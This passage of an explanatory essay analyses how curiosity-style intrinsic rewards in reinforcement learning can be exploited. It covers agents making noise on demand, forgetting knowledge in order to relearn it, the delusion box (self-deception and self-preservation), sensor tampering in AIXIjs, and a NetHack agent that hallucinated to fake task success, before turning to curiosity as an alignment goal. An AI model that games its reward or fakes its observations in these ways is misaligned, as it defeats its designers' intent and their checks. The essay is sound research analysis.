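FARCuriosity generally helped most in games whose images varied a lot. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it divided *Montezuma's Revenge* in the wrong places because the agent saw few different rooms. Less forgetting may not explain all the gains. A new network makes large errors on everything, so each division also raises the reward in the area the agent has just entered. In *Jamesbond*, this extra reward could push the agent forward even if the old network had forgotten nothing.

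Successor features can suffer from forgetting too. They are stable only while the agent's actions keep having the same effects. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies environments where those effects change. Both the basic features and the successor features then have to adapt, and new learning can interfere with earlier learning.

A reward that rises after forgetting can also be useful. *CURIOUS* (2018) trained a simulated robot arm on several skills and favoured those whose success rate was rising or falling fastest. In one run, the arm began to lose its ability to pick up and place a cube, so the system practised that skill more. In a more controlled test, the experimenters shifted the perceived position of one cube partway through training. The arm regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 when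 it chose skills at random.

Whether the agent should go back depends on what it has forgotten. Random Network Distillation uses its predictions only to measure novelty, so returning to a place to relearn them wastes the agent's time. In McLeod and colleagues' system, accurate predictions are the goal, so the agent should return and relearn any it has forgotten. However, rewarding the agent for relearning also gives it an incentive to forget.

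## Ways an agent can exploit a reward for learning

Forgetting something in order to relearn it would be reward exploitation, earning high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) connects reward exploitation with Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An agent can exploit a reward for learning by acting on the world, on its own prediction learner, or on the channel that brings observations to the learner.

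| What the agent acts on | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Switching on a source of noise | Observed in trained agents |
| The prediction learner | Losing knowledge in order to regain it | Calculated below for a one-weight learner; conjectured for neural networks, which do forget unintentionally |
| The observation channel | Replacing its own inputs | Argued for idealised agents; observed for a task reward, and for learning rewards when the replacement is noise |

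### Making noise on demand

Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on by accident with a remote control. If the noise from that first accidental press brings reward, reinforcement learning makes another press more likely, and the agent can then produce its own reward wherever it has the remote. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned far more slowly when Burda and colleagues gave them a switchable television, and explored much less when Hou and colleagues added a noise control to *MountainCar*. An ordinary part of the environment can also act as the switch, as the boundary between two rooms did in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

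An agent that presses an unfamiliar switch is at first learning what the switch does, so the early presses are not exploitation. Suppose each press shows one frame of static, and the agent is a Bayesian learner that knows the noise variance but not the mean. After the first frame, the next 1,000 frames give a total information gain of ½ ln 1001, or about 3.5, and the 1,000 after that give only 0.35. A reward for absolute error totals about 800 for every 1,000 frames. The early presses therefore produce the learning that both rewards are meant to encourage, but only the reward for error gives the agent a strong reason to continue.

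### Forgetting and relearning

Hwang and colleagues found that the reward for a familiar image rose after a network had forgotten it. The forgetting was a side effect of training on other images, and the agent in their grid test moved at random, so it could not have been causing the forgetting on purpose. To exploit forgetting, an agent would have to learn that some detour makes the predictions worse and that returning afterwards brings reward. The experiments do not show an agent doing this, but a very small system is enough to demonstrate the incentive.

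Suppose the robot has a single weight for predicting two blank walls, one with the value 0 and the other with the value 10, and that α = 0.5. If the robot keeps looking at one wall, its reward for weight change fades to zero. If it alternates between them, the estimate settles into swinging between 3.33 and 6.67, so each look earns 3.33, compared with 0.46 for a look at the static. The robot can earn this forever, even though neither wall is noisy or drifting, and no other way of looking earns more in the long run.

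The robot can gain reward from the alternation without planning it. The wall it looks at less becomes more rewarding, so the gradient bandit's preferences move towards an even split. Looking at random in this way still earns 2.5 per look.

None of this improves the predictions overall, because the absolute errors for the two walls always add up to 10 while the estimate is between 0 and 10, so each look reduces one error exactly as much as it increases the other. A neural network with enough capacity for both predictions might forget much less at each switch, so the exploit would yield less reward and be harder to discover.

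### What a cycle earns

Suppose the system measures error on a fixed set of recorded observations that it does not train on. The error falls from 1.0 to 0.2 as the agent learns, and then the agent drives it back up to 1.0. The agent does this ten times.

| Reward | Each fall | Each rise | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed improvement | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Improvement, counted only when positive | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
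| Absolute change in error | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16 |

With signed improvement, the agent loses on each rise what it gained on the fall before. If E₀ is the error at the start and E_T the error after T steps, then all the errors in between cancel:

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

The total depends only on where the error starts and ends, so the agent cannot increase it by going round in circles.

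Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general result of this kind in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They studied shaping rewards, which designers add to a task reward to speed up learning. One of their examples was a simulated bicycle whose rider received a reward for getting closer to a goal but no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. This is the same mistake as counting improvement only when it is positive. Their solution was to choose a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

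F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Adding a reward of this form does not change which policies are optimal for the task. To apply the result here, the state has to include the prediction learner's weights, and the potential is minus the error on the test set. With γ = 1, F is then the signed improvement.

The theorem concerns an addition to a task reward, so it offers less than it seems to when the intrinsic reward is the whole objective. With discounting, the total of F over T steps is E₀ − γᵀE_T. This approaches E₀ whatever the agent does, so an agent with no other reward has no reason to learn anything. The plain difference between successive errors does give it a reason. Over an unlimited future, the discounted total of that difference is

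E₀ − (1 − γ)(E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + …)

so the agent does best by getting the error low early and keeping it low. For example, with γ = 0.9, learning everything in one step and then retaining it is worth 0.8, but learning and forgetting on alternate steps forever is worth only 0.42.

A fixed test set also prevents the agent from faking improvement by turning noise up and down, because its recordings don't change. But someone has to collect those recordings before the agent explores, and they must cover whatever the designer wants the agent to learn. Recordings of the gauge would also soon be out of date.

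### Measuring error only where the agent is

Most rewards in practical use measure error only at the agent's current place. Suppose the robot learns about place A, which lowers the error there from 1.0 to 0.2 and earns a reward of 0.8. It then goes to place B, where training pushes the error for A back up to 1.0. The system does not measure the error at A during this time, so it never subtracts the 0.8. When the robot returns, it can earn the same 0.8 again. Ten rounds earn 8 from A alone, the same as if the system counted only decreases in error.

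The algebra shows where the protection disappears. Let E(w, x) be the error at place x when the learner's weights are w. A look at x that changes the weights to w′ earns E(w, x) − E(w′, x), and these rewards add up to

first error − last error + sum over all moves of [E(w, new place) − E(w, old place)]

The last term is the jump in measured error whenever the agent moves. It would be zero with a fixed test set, but here the agent can make it arbitrarily large by always moving to a place it has forgotten.

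Some systems already keep a record that restores most of the protection. If Schmidhuber's confidence module has a separate estimate for each place, it still predicts an error of 0.2 when the robot returns to A, so the actual error of 1.0 brings a negative reward. When the robot alternates between the two walls, the error is 6.67 every time, so the module learns to predict that value and the reward fades to zero. However, the record must last longer than the knowledge it describes. A confidence module that is itself a neural network trained on the same stream of data may also lose its estimate for A.

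The ideal reward of Bhaskara and Wang does subtract for forgetting, because it retests the learner on its whole history. But every return to A adds another copy of the same observation to that history. If one look is enough to relearn A, an agent that forgets A before each return earns ten times 0.8, or 8, over ten visits, provided that it stops while its error is low. An agent that learns A on the first visit and remembers it earns only 0.8, so the ideal reward can still favour repeated forgetting and relearning.

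Their practical reward can be exploited even without that condition. It is the current error minus an estimate of the noise floor, so the agent loses no reward when its error at A rises while it is elsewhere. If the floor is 0.2, the agent earns 0.8 each time it returns to A, whether or not it forgets everything at the end.

### The delusion box

An agent could change what the learner receives without changing the world or the learner. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a hypothetical device called the delusion box. All observations from the environment pass through the box before they reach the agent. At first the box leaves them unchanged, but as part of each action the agent can program it to replace them with anything the agent likes.

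Ring and Orseau considered four agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and plans the best actions. Nobody could build such an agent because it requires unlimited computation. The four agents differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal in its observations | Uses the box to give itself the maximum reward |
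| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Uses the box to fake those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Uses the box to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can by a distant future time | Does not use the box consistently |

The first two agents do not have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If the reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it thinks the box is more than 67% likely to exist. For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of the goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it with the box takes three, the agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/128.

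The prediction-seeking agent makes errors while it learns about its surroundings, but it needs fewer errors to become convinced that there is a box than to learn exactly which environment it is in. It can then use the box to block out the world and stop making errors, so the box serves as a dark room that it can enter from anywhere.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it chose the program and can work out what the program will show. Every environment that contains a box would show the same thing, so the observation cannot help the agent tell which one is real. The agent has to let real observations through to rule out more environments.

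Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems. Their argument about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses actions, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The argument also does not rule out occasional use of the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own code. The reward-seeking agent already gets the maximum reward from its box, so it only has to protect its code, and under certain conditions it behaves exactly like an agent that values only survival. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to notice threats, but it makes prediction errors when it does. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, but survival alone does not achieve its goal. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable basis for artificial general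 intelligence.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software project that runs scaled-down versions of such agents, includes a simple test of the reward-seeking case. One tile in a grid let the agent alter its sensors so that every observation carried a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent explored normally until the tile came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight to it and ignored everything else. Because this agent was maximising a task reward, the test confirms the argument only for reward-seeking agents, not for agents rewarded for learning.

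*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a different remedy, which is to define what the agent values in terms of its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. An agent that wants a door to be closed would then gain nothing from a fake picture of a closed door. This remedy needs an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will fail in simpler and more serious ways anyway. However, an agent rewarded for learning normally starts with an inaccurate model.

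### When the learner cannot predict the agent

In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained the intuition behind the argument, which is that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot give itself new knowledge, because it already knows anything it could supply. This holds for a single ideal reasoner but can fail when one part of the system acts and another predicts, as in the robot.

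Suppose the robot's behaviour agent controls a delusion box and makes it alternate between 0 and 10. The sequence is regular, but the one-weight learner can represent only one value. Its errors are the same as with the two walls, so the robot receives 6.67 per look from a reward for absolute error and 3.33 from a reward for weight change. A more capable learner would learn to predict this sequence, but the behaviour agent could switch to one that was still too complex for that learner.

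Hou and colleagues' tests come close to this, because the noise in *MountainCar* and in one of their mazes replaced the agent's usual observations. The agent could choose when this happened but not what it saw instead.

### Seeking information when the world is random

The original knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box, but Orseau acknowledged in the interview that it works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always produce the same observations. In a random environment, it may treat noise as information and watch a detuned television (the "noisy TV") forever.

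*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines two versions of knowledge-seeking that separate the problem. An entropy-seeking agent wants its future observations to be as unpredictable as possible, given what it believes. An information-seeking agent wants the largest expected fall in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. For one observation, the two quantities are related by

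entropy of the observation = information gain + average entropy of the noise

where the last term averages over the environments the agent considers possible. In deterministic environments there is no noise, so the two agents want the same thing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both eventually act optimally in all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate.

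Suppose an agent can watch a screen that shows one of eight equally likely patterns, or pull a lever that turns on either a red or a green light. The agent knows how the screen works, and it knows that the lever always gives the same colour, but not which one. Watching the screen has an entropy of three bits and an information gain of zero, whereas the first pull of the lever has one bit of each. An agent rewarded for entropy watches the screen forever, while an agent rewarded for information gain pulls the lever once and then has no reason to prefer either action.

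Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that the information-seeking agent, which they call KL-KSA, does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. These results hold for any countable set of random environments (one whose members can be listed one after another), including the set of all computable ones.

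The cycle argument does not apply to this agent either. Information gain is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards, so it is a signed difference, like improvement on a fixed test set. An agent that starts out believing 16 worlds are equally likely can gain at most four bits in total, however long it explores. If a misleading observation makes the agent less certain, the gain is negative.

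The *AIXIjs* experiments compared an entropy-seeking agent, an information-seeking agent and a third called Square, which seeks improbable observations and closely resembles Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), such agents differ only in their utility functions, so the comparison isolates the effect of what they value. When a tile next to the starting point produced random observations, the entropy-seeking and Square agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

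In a second test, the grid contained one dispenser, which gave out a task reward 75% of the time, and no special noise tile. The table shows how much of the grid each agent had explored after 200 steps with each of two models of the grid, averaged over 50 runs.

| Agent | Model with exactly one dispenser | Model with separate beliefs about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% | 98.8% |
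| Square | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Entropy-seeking | 65.9% | 72.7% |

With the first model, an agent that finds the dispenser has resolved all the uncertainty the model allows. The information-seeking agent then wanders at random, because no action has any value to it. The other two agents stay at the dispenser, whose payouts are the only randomness left. As a result, they collected more task reward than the agent built to seek it, a result that *AIXIjs* could not explain.

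### Assumptions that real learners do not meet

These proofs assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible from the start. The table shows how much this set can affect exploration, since the same reward led to nearly complete exploration with one model and much less with the other. If the set doesn't include the true environment, the agent may never settle on an accurate belief, and a change in its beliefs may not bring it closer to the truth.

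The agent must also update its beliefs exactly and use them to plan ahead. In *AIXIjs*, the computation for the information-seeking agent grows with the square of the number of possible environments, and typical runs included at most 100. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) concludes that information gain remains hard to estimate efficiently and to use in difficult tasks. Practical systems therefore use substitutes such as weight change, which the proofs do not cover.

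Everitt and Hutter argue that ideal Bayesian agents are worth studying because intelligent agents have an incentive to become more like them. They also warn that results about ideal agents may not fully apply to neural networks, which update imperfectly on new data.

Perfect memory matters most for the forgetting exploit, in which an agent loses knowledge and earns reward again for regaining it. Unlike a neural network, an ideal agent keeps its whole history and cannot forget what it has learned. Orseau told MIRI that if the environment can change an agent's memory, it seems difficult in general for the agent to notice. A reward that measures only the size of each change in belief is especially vulnerable when an agent can forget, because the reward is never negative and the agent therefore receives no penalty for losing knowledge.

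The total available information may also be unlimited. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a finite planning horizon and notes that an infinite one needs either discounting or initial beliefs with finite entropy. The Bayesian learner watching static meets neither condition if it plans over an infinite future without discounting. Its total information gain from the screen after n frames is ½ ln(n + 1), which grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

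Even the guarantee for entropy-seeking in deterministic environments depends on the agent's probabilities for the next observation adding up to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the world may end instead of producing an observation. One action would reveal which of two environments the agent is in, but has only a 10% chance of producing an observation. The other has a 50% chance but reveals nothing about the environment. The entropy-seeking agent values the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second.

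Real behaviour agents are also far from ideal, which makes some exploits less likely. An ideal planner can foresee that a detour will make it forget, but most trained agents have to find an exploit by chance before reinforcement learning can make it more common. In the *AIXIjs* test, even the planning agent ignored the sensor tile until the tile was six steps away. Improving the behaviour agent without improving the prediction learner would remove this protection and leave the exploits in place.

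## Combining an intrinsic reward with a task reward

Most systems multiply the intrinsic reward by a weight, β, and add the result to a task reward. An agent that exploits the intrinsic reward may therefore leave the task undone. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers typically still fix β in advance and tune it by hand.

### A steady bonus and a fading one

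Suppose the robot is in front of the static, 20 steps from a switch. Pressing the switch earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The path to the switch is fully predictable, so walking it earns no bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, the task reward is worth 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83 now if the robot leaves at once.

Suppose the intrinsic reward is the absolute error, which averages 0.92 per look, and β = 0.02. Each look then adds 0.0184 on average, less than 2% of the reward for pressing the switch. But watching forever is worth 0.0184 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.84, more than twice as much as leaving, so the best policy never presses the switch.

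Each extra look delays the task reward by one step, which loses 1% of 0.83, or 0.0083. The robot faces the same choice after every look, so any steady bonus above 0.0083 keeps it there forever. This happens whenever β is above 0.009. With a discount factor of 0.999, waiting loses less of the task reward and the limit on β falls to about 0.001, so a more far-sighted robot is easier to distract. The result also depends on the switch ending the episode. If the robot could earn the task reward every 20 steps, doing so would be worth about 4.5, and the robot would choose it over watching the static.

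A bonus that fades, such as 1/√n for the nth look, could replace the error. With β = 0.02, the weighted bonus drops below 0.0083 at the sixth look, so the robot watches five times and leaves. With β = 0.2, it watches almost 600 times. A fading bonus therefore doesn't change the final behaviour, but a badly chosen weight can still waste a lot of time. If the system resets its counts at the start of each episode, the robot wastes that time in every episode.

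A bonus that should fade does not always fade. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent learning to play *Pokémon Red* that earned a novelty reward whenever the screen differed enough from every stored screen. In the starting town, animated water, flowers and walking characters kept combining into new screens, so the agent stayed there. Raising the threshold for novelty solved the problem.

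The best β also depends on the scale of the task reward. If the switch gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the largest workable β would be ten times as large. *IncentRL* (2026), which subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward, points out that multiplying the task reward and β by the same number leaves the best policies unchanged. A weight of 1 therefore does not mean the two terms are balanced.

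### Similar scores, different behaviour

Researchers usually judge a bonus by the agent's final task reward, which can hide changes in its behaviour. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, also recorded where their agents went. They used five MiniGrid maps: an empty room, four connected rooms, a room with two doors that the agent must open in the right order, and two maps, one small and one large, each with a locked door and a key. The agent received a task reward only when it succeeded, and a larger one if it succeeded quickly.

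The experimenters compared agents with no intrinsic reward to agents with one of three bonuses. State Count gives a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. Max Entropy rewards the agent for the randomness of its choices. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the only one of the three based on a prediction learner, rewards prediction error. They ran each combination ten times and tuned β for each map and bonus. The tuned values ranged from 0.000001 to 1.

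The bonuses helped on some maps and hurt on others. On the small key map, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while agents with State Count or the curiosity module succeeded in all ten. On the large key map, only agents with State Count succeeded, in four runs. In the four connected rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average task reward. Agents with Max Entropy or the curiosity module spent too much time searching inside rooms instead of moving between them.

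In the empty room, most agents scored about the same because any reasonably direct path earns more than 0.9, but the bonus changed which routes they took. The fastest route follows the top wall and then the right-hand wall, with a single turn. Agents without a bonus often took it but sometimes went along the bottom. Max Entropy agents improved on this by keeping to the top, while State Count agents used a wider variety of paths.

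Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured such changes by comparing the share of time each agent spent in each cell with the share for the agent without a bonus, then adding up the absolute differences. The result is 0 for identical patterns and 2 for patterns with no overlap. State Count scored 0.42 in the empty room, which means it distributed about a fifth of its time differently from the agent without a bonus.

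They also tested a remedy, Generalized Reward Matching, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). This method gives the robot the intrinsic reward as usual but deducts it again by the end of the episode. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction has to grow with the delay, so a bonus of 0.0184 leads to a deduction of 0.0304 fifty steps later. The robot then gains nothing overall by watching the static until the episode ends, so pressing the switch is the best policy again. The paper proves that the method is equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policies. Deducting each bonus immediately would also preserve them, but would leave no bonus to guide learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method works only for tasks divided into episodes.

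The table shows the divergence from the agent without a bonus, before and after adding the remedy. It leaves out the large key map, where most agents never learned the task.

| Map | State Count | Max Entropy | Curiosity module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small key map | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.49 |
| Empty room | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.32 |
| Four rooms | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
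| Two doors | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.55 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The remedy brought behaviour closer to the baseline in only five of twelve cases. Its effect on the task was also mixed. With State Count, the remedy raised successful runs from four to six on the large key map but lowered them from ten to seven on the map with two doors. Max Entropy agents on the two-door map had learned to ignore the second door, and the remedy got them to open both, though they moved erratically.

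The theorem is about optimal policies, not what an agent has learned by the time training stops, so these results do not contradict it. Being close to the baseline is also not always desirable, because the baseline took inefficient routes.

Chance probably accounts for a good deal of the measured divergence. On the map with two doors, the curiosity module had a weight of 0.000001, yet its divergence was still 0.77. A bonus that small can hardly change which policy is best, although it might influence early training, before the agent has found any task reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report how far two separately trained agents without a bonus would differ, so it is hard to say how much of the change the bonuses caused.

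### Adjusting the weight during training

Two papers from 2022 had already tried to keep the benefits of a bonus without letting it change the final behaviour. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) requires the policy that maximises the sum of task reward and bonus to also earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone.

Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy would earn, so their method trains a second policy on the task reward only and uses it as the reference. The main policy then maximises

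(1 + k) × task reward + intrinsic reward

together with a term that compares it with the reference. The multiplier k, which cannot be negative, adjusts itself. When the main policy earns less task reward than the reference, k rises and the task counts for more. When the main policy earns more, exploration seems to be paying off, so k falls. At k = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and at k = 9 the task reward counts ten times as much.

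The paper demonstrates the problem in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appear at random places in the corridor each episode, so they keep producing a bonus from Random Network Distillation. An agent maximising the ordinary sum did worse than one with no bonus, because the dots distracted it. With the constraint, k fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the goal, and then rose. The constrained agent did slightly better than the one with no bonus.

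Chen and colleagues then compared several methods, all using Random Network Distillation, on 61 Atari games. The table gives the estimated chance, across games and runs, that each method beats an agent trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Chance of beating the task reward alone |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.49 |
| Fixed weight, task reward rescaled | 0.54 |
| Weight that shrinks on a schedule | 0.57 |
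| Separate policies kept similar, no constraint | 0.51 |
| Constraint with automatic weight | 0.65 |

With a fixed weight, adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. Shrinking the weight helped, and adjusting it automatically helped more. One reason is that no single schedule suits every game. In most games k rose during training, but in some, such as *Carnival*, it fell, which means the agent needed more exploration towards the end. Even with the constraint, the agent did worse than the one with no bonus about a third of the time. In the games where the bonus was most useful, the constrained method's average score was slightly higher than that of the rescaled fixed weight, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

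The method needs a second policy, a second set of value estimates and a procedure that alternates between training the two policies. It saves data by using one policy's experience to evaluate the other, but this evaluation is accurate only while the two behave similarly. The second policy also serves as the reference for the constraint, so if it has converged to a poor solution, the constraint allows the main policy to converge to one too. Preliminary tests with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module gave less consistent gains, so the automatic weight may still need some tuning for each kind of bonus.

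Capping the bonus is simpler. *ICPO* (2025), a method for training language models, rewards correct answers and formatting, then adds a score based on the model's own preferences among its responses. The cap on this score is proportional to the size of the other reward, so the score adds nothing when that reward is zero. This suits tasks where each response receives one reward. Capping the bonus on each step would do little for the robot, whose bonus is small at each step and becomes a problem only as it accumulates.

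### One policy to explore, another for the task

The other 2022 approach uses separate policies for exploration and for the task. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) train an exploration policy on the usual sum of task and intrinsic rewards, and this policy chooses all the actions during training. A task policy learns from the same recorded experience, using only the task reward. After training, the designer keeps only the task policy, whose objective never included the intrinsic bonus.

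Schäfer and colleagues built Hallway to test agents when exploring conflicts with doing the task. The agent has to walk right to a goal and stay there. It earns 1 when it first reaches the goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stays, but it also gets a reward of −0.01 each time it moves right or stays still. Some versions have empty cells beyond the goal, where the agent can earn intrinsic reward for exploring but no task reward. In DeepSea, by contrast, the goal is in the far corner of a grid, so exploring leads towards it.

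The experiments varied the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 100 and how quickly the bonus faded. Small changes to either could decide whether ordinary agents learned anything. On a small DeepSea grid, two of the three versions with separate policies came close to the best possible score at almost every weight. In Hallway, separating the policies helped only a little, and very large or very small weights still prevented learning.

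In some of the harder tasks, agents with separate policies reached high scores in up to 40% fewer episodes. But across eleven tasks, an agent trained on the ordinary sum had the highest average score over training in eight, an agent with separate policies had it in two, and one was a tie. This count favours the ordinary agents, because it included ten of them with a bonus and only six agents with separate policies.

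The main drawback, besides having to train two policies, is that the task policy learns from actions it did not choose. Two of the three versions correct for this by weighting each update by the task policy's probability of taking the action divided by the exploration policy's. If the task policy would take an action half the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50, and one chance event can disrupt learning. Large ratios coincided with some of the sudden drops in score. Penalizing differences between the policies made training steadier, but it also restores some of the bonus's influence on the task policy.

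Separating the two policies also cannot make up for experience that the exploration policy never collects. In the switch example, the exploration policy may settle in front of the static before it reaches the switch. The task policy would get no reward for watching static, but it would have no data from which to learn that the switch leads to task reward.

### Hallucinating the goal in *NetHack*

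These repairs all assume that the task reward is correct and that the bonus might mislead the agent. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) reports a case where the bonus led an agent to a flaw in the task reward.

Klissarov and colleagues worked with *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. Their intrinsic reward came from the preferences of a language model, Llama 2, rather than from prediction learning. They showed Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which one was the better sign of progress. They then trained a reward model on its preferences. They call this reward intrinsic, but it would not count as intrinsic under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition because it depends on what the messages mean.

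The system divides the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so the reward is an eighth as large the second time. The total reward for a message in an episode can't exceed about 1.2 times the first reward. When the experimenters removed this division in a test on the game score, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to interact with objects that it had no actions for using.

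With this reward alone, the agent played cautiously and survived longer than one trained on the game score. It killed its pet in 33% of games, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score, which gives points for killing the pet.

In the oracle task, the agent receives a task reward of 50 for standing next to a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down. With the task reward alone, agents made no meaningful progress. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

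1. Survive for thousands of steps until a yellow mold, a monster containing a hallucinogen, turns up.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate, so that monsters appear as other characters.
3. Find another monster and stay beside it without attacking.
4. Wait until the monster looks like the oracle.

The environment checks only whether the oracle's symbol is next to the agent, so it counted the hallucination as success.

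Each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own, but the two together led to bad behaviour, which Klissarov and colleagues call "misalignment by composition". The task reward alone led to acceptable behaviour mostly because the agent was not skilled enough to misbehave. The faulty check was there from the start, and the other reward taught the agent to fight and survive long enough to reach it.

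The task reward had a weight of 10 in the sum and the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.1, so the bonus did not outweigh the task. The agent was pursuing the task reward as the environment calculated it. Constraining it to earn as much task reward as possible would therefore not have ruled out the hallucination, and a separate task policy learning from the same experience could have learned the trick too. Klissarov and colleagues ruled it out with a better check, which counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Under this check, the agent still found the oracle in some games, though less often than it had appeared to before.

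Earlier algorithms had not found the trick in this environment. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers should never assume an environment is free of exploits, because a more capable search may find one that weaker methods missed. The same agent could also miss the trick. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without substantially changing their meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The faulty check was still in place, but a designer who tried only the reworded version would have seen good behaviour and had no reason to suspect the task reward.

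## What these results imply for AI alignment

The *NetHack* agent that found its oracle by hallucinating earned the task reward without doing what its designers wanted. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Research on intrinsic rewards is relevant to three claims about alignment: that curiosity could be a safe goal for a very capable AI, that reward functions deserve their own research field, and that a trained agent pursues its reward.

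### Curiosity as a safe goal

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a goal for AI when he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, reported that the company would seek to "understand the universe". Musk argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would require choosing whose morality to program.

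Musk has kept to the idea since then. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) gives the three as truth, beauty and curiosity. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk argued that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want more intelligence, of more kinds, and would want to see where humanity goes. He said that eliminating humanity would make room for a few more identical robots but would lose all the information that humans provide. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties, and did not expect humans to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. SpaceX has acquired xAI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

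Musk is betting that humanity is like the robot's gauge rather than the wall. The robot runs out of things to learn about a wall, but people keep changing, so an AI could keep learning from them. This is reasonable, but the gauge keeps the robot's attention only while nothing else offers more reward. Humanity would therefore have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than rocks. Patel raised this objection, and Musk's answer about identical robots does not address a world full of varied ones.

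The robot also can't affect the gauge by looking at it, whereas a powerful AI could greatly affect the people it studies. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also decide that it would learn more by scanning people and running simulations of them that need few resources than by leaving them alone. The definitions of intrinsic reward don't rule this out, because they measure the learner's state and not the welfare of whatever it is learning about.

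Alexander also expects the AI to lose interest once it has learned enough about flourishing humans. An agent rewarded for information gain does lose interest when the number of possible worlds is finite, because once it knows which world it is in, it has no further reason to preserve that world.

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody could reliably give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Suppose developers reward an AI for every action that seems curious, and it finds Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. Several different goals would produce this behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour later. Alexander's examples resemble failures that researchers have already seen or calculated in much smaller systems.

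| What the AI might have learned to value | What it might eventually do | Small-scale counterpart |
|---|---|---|
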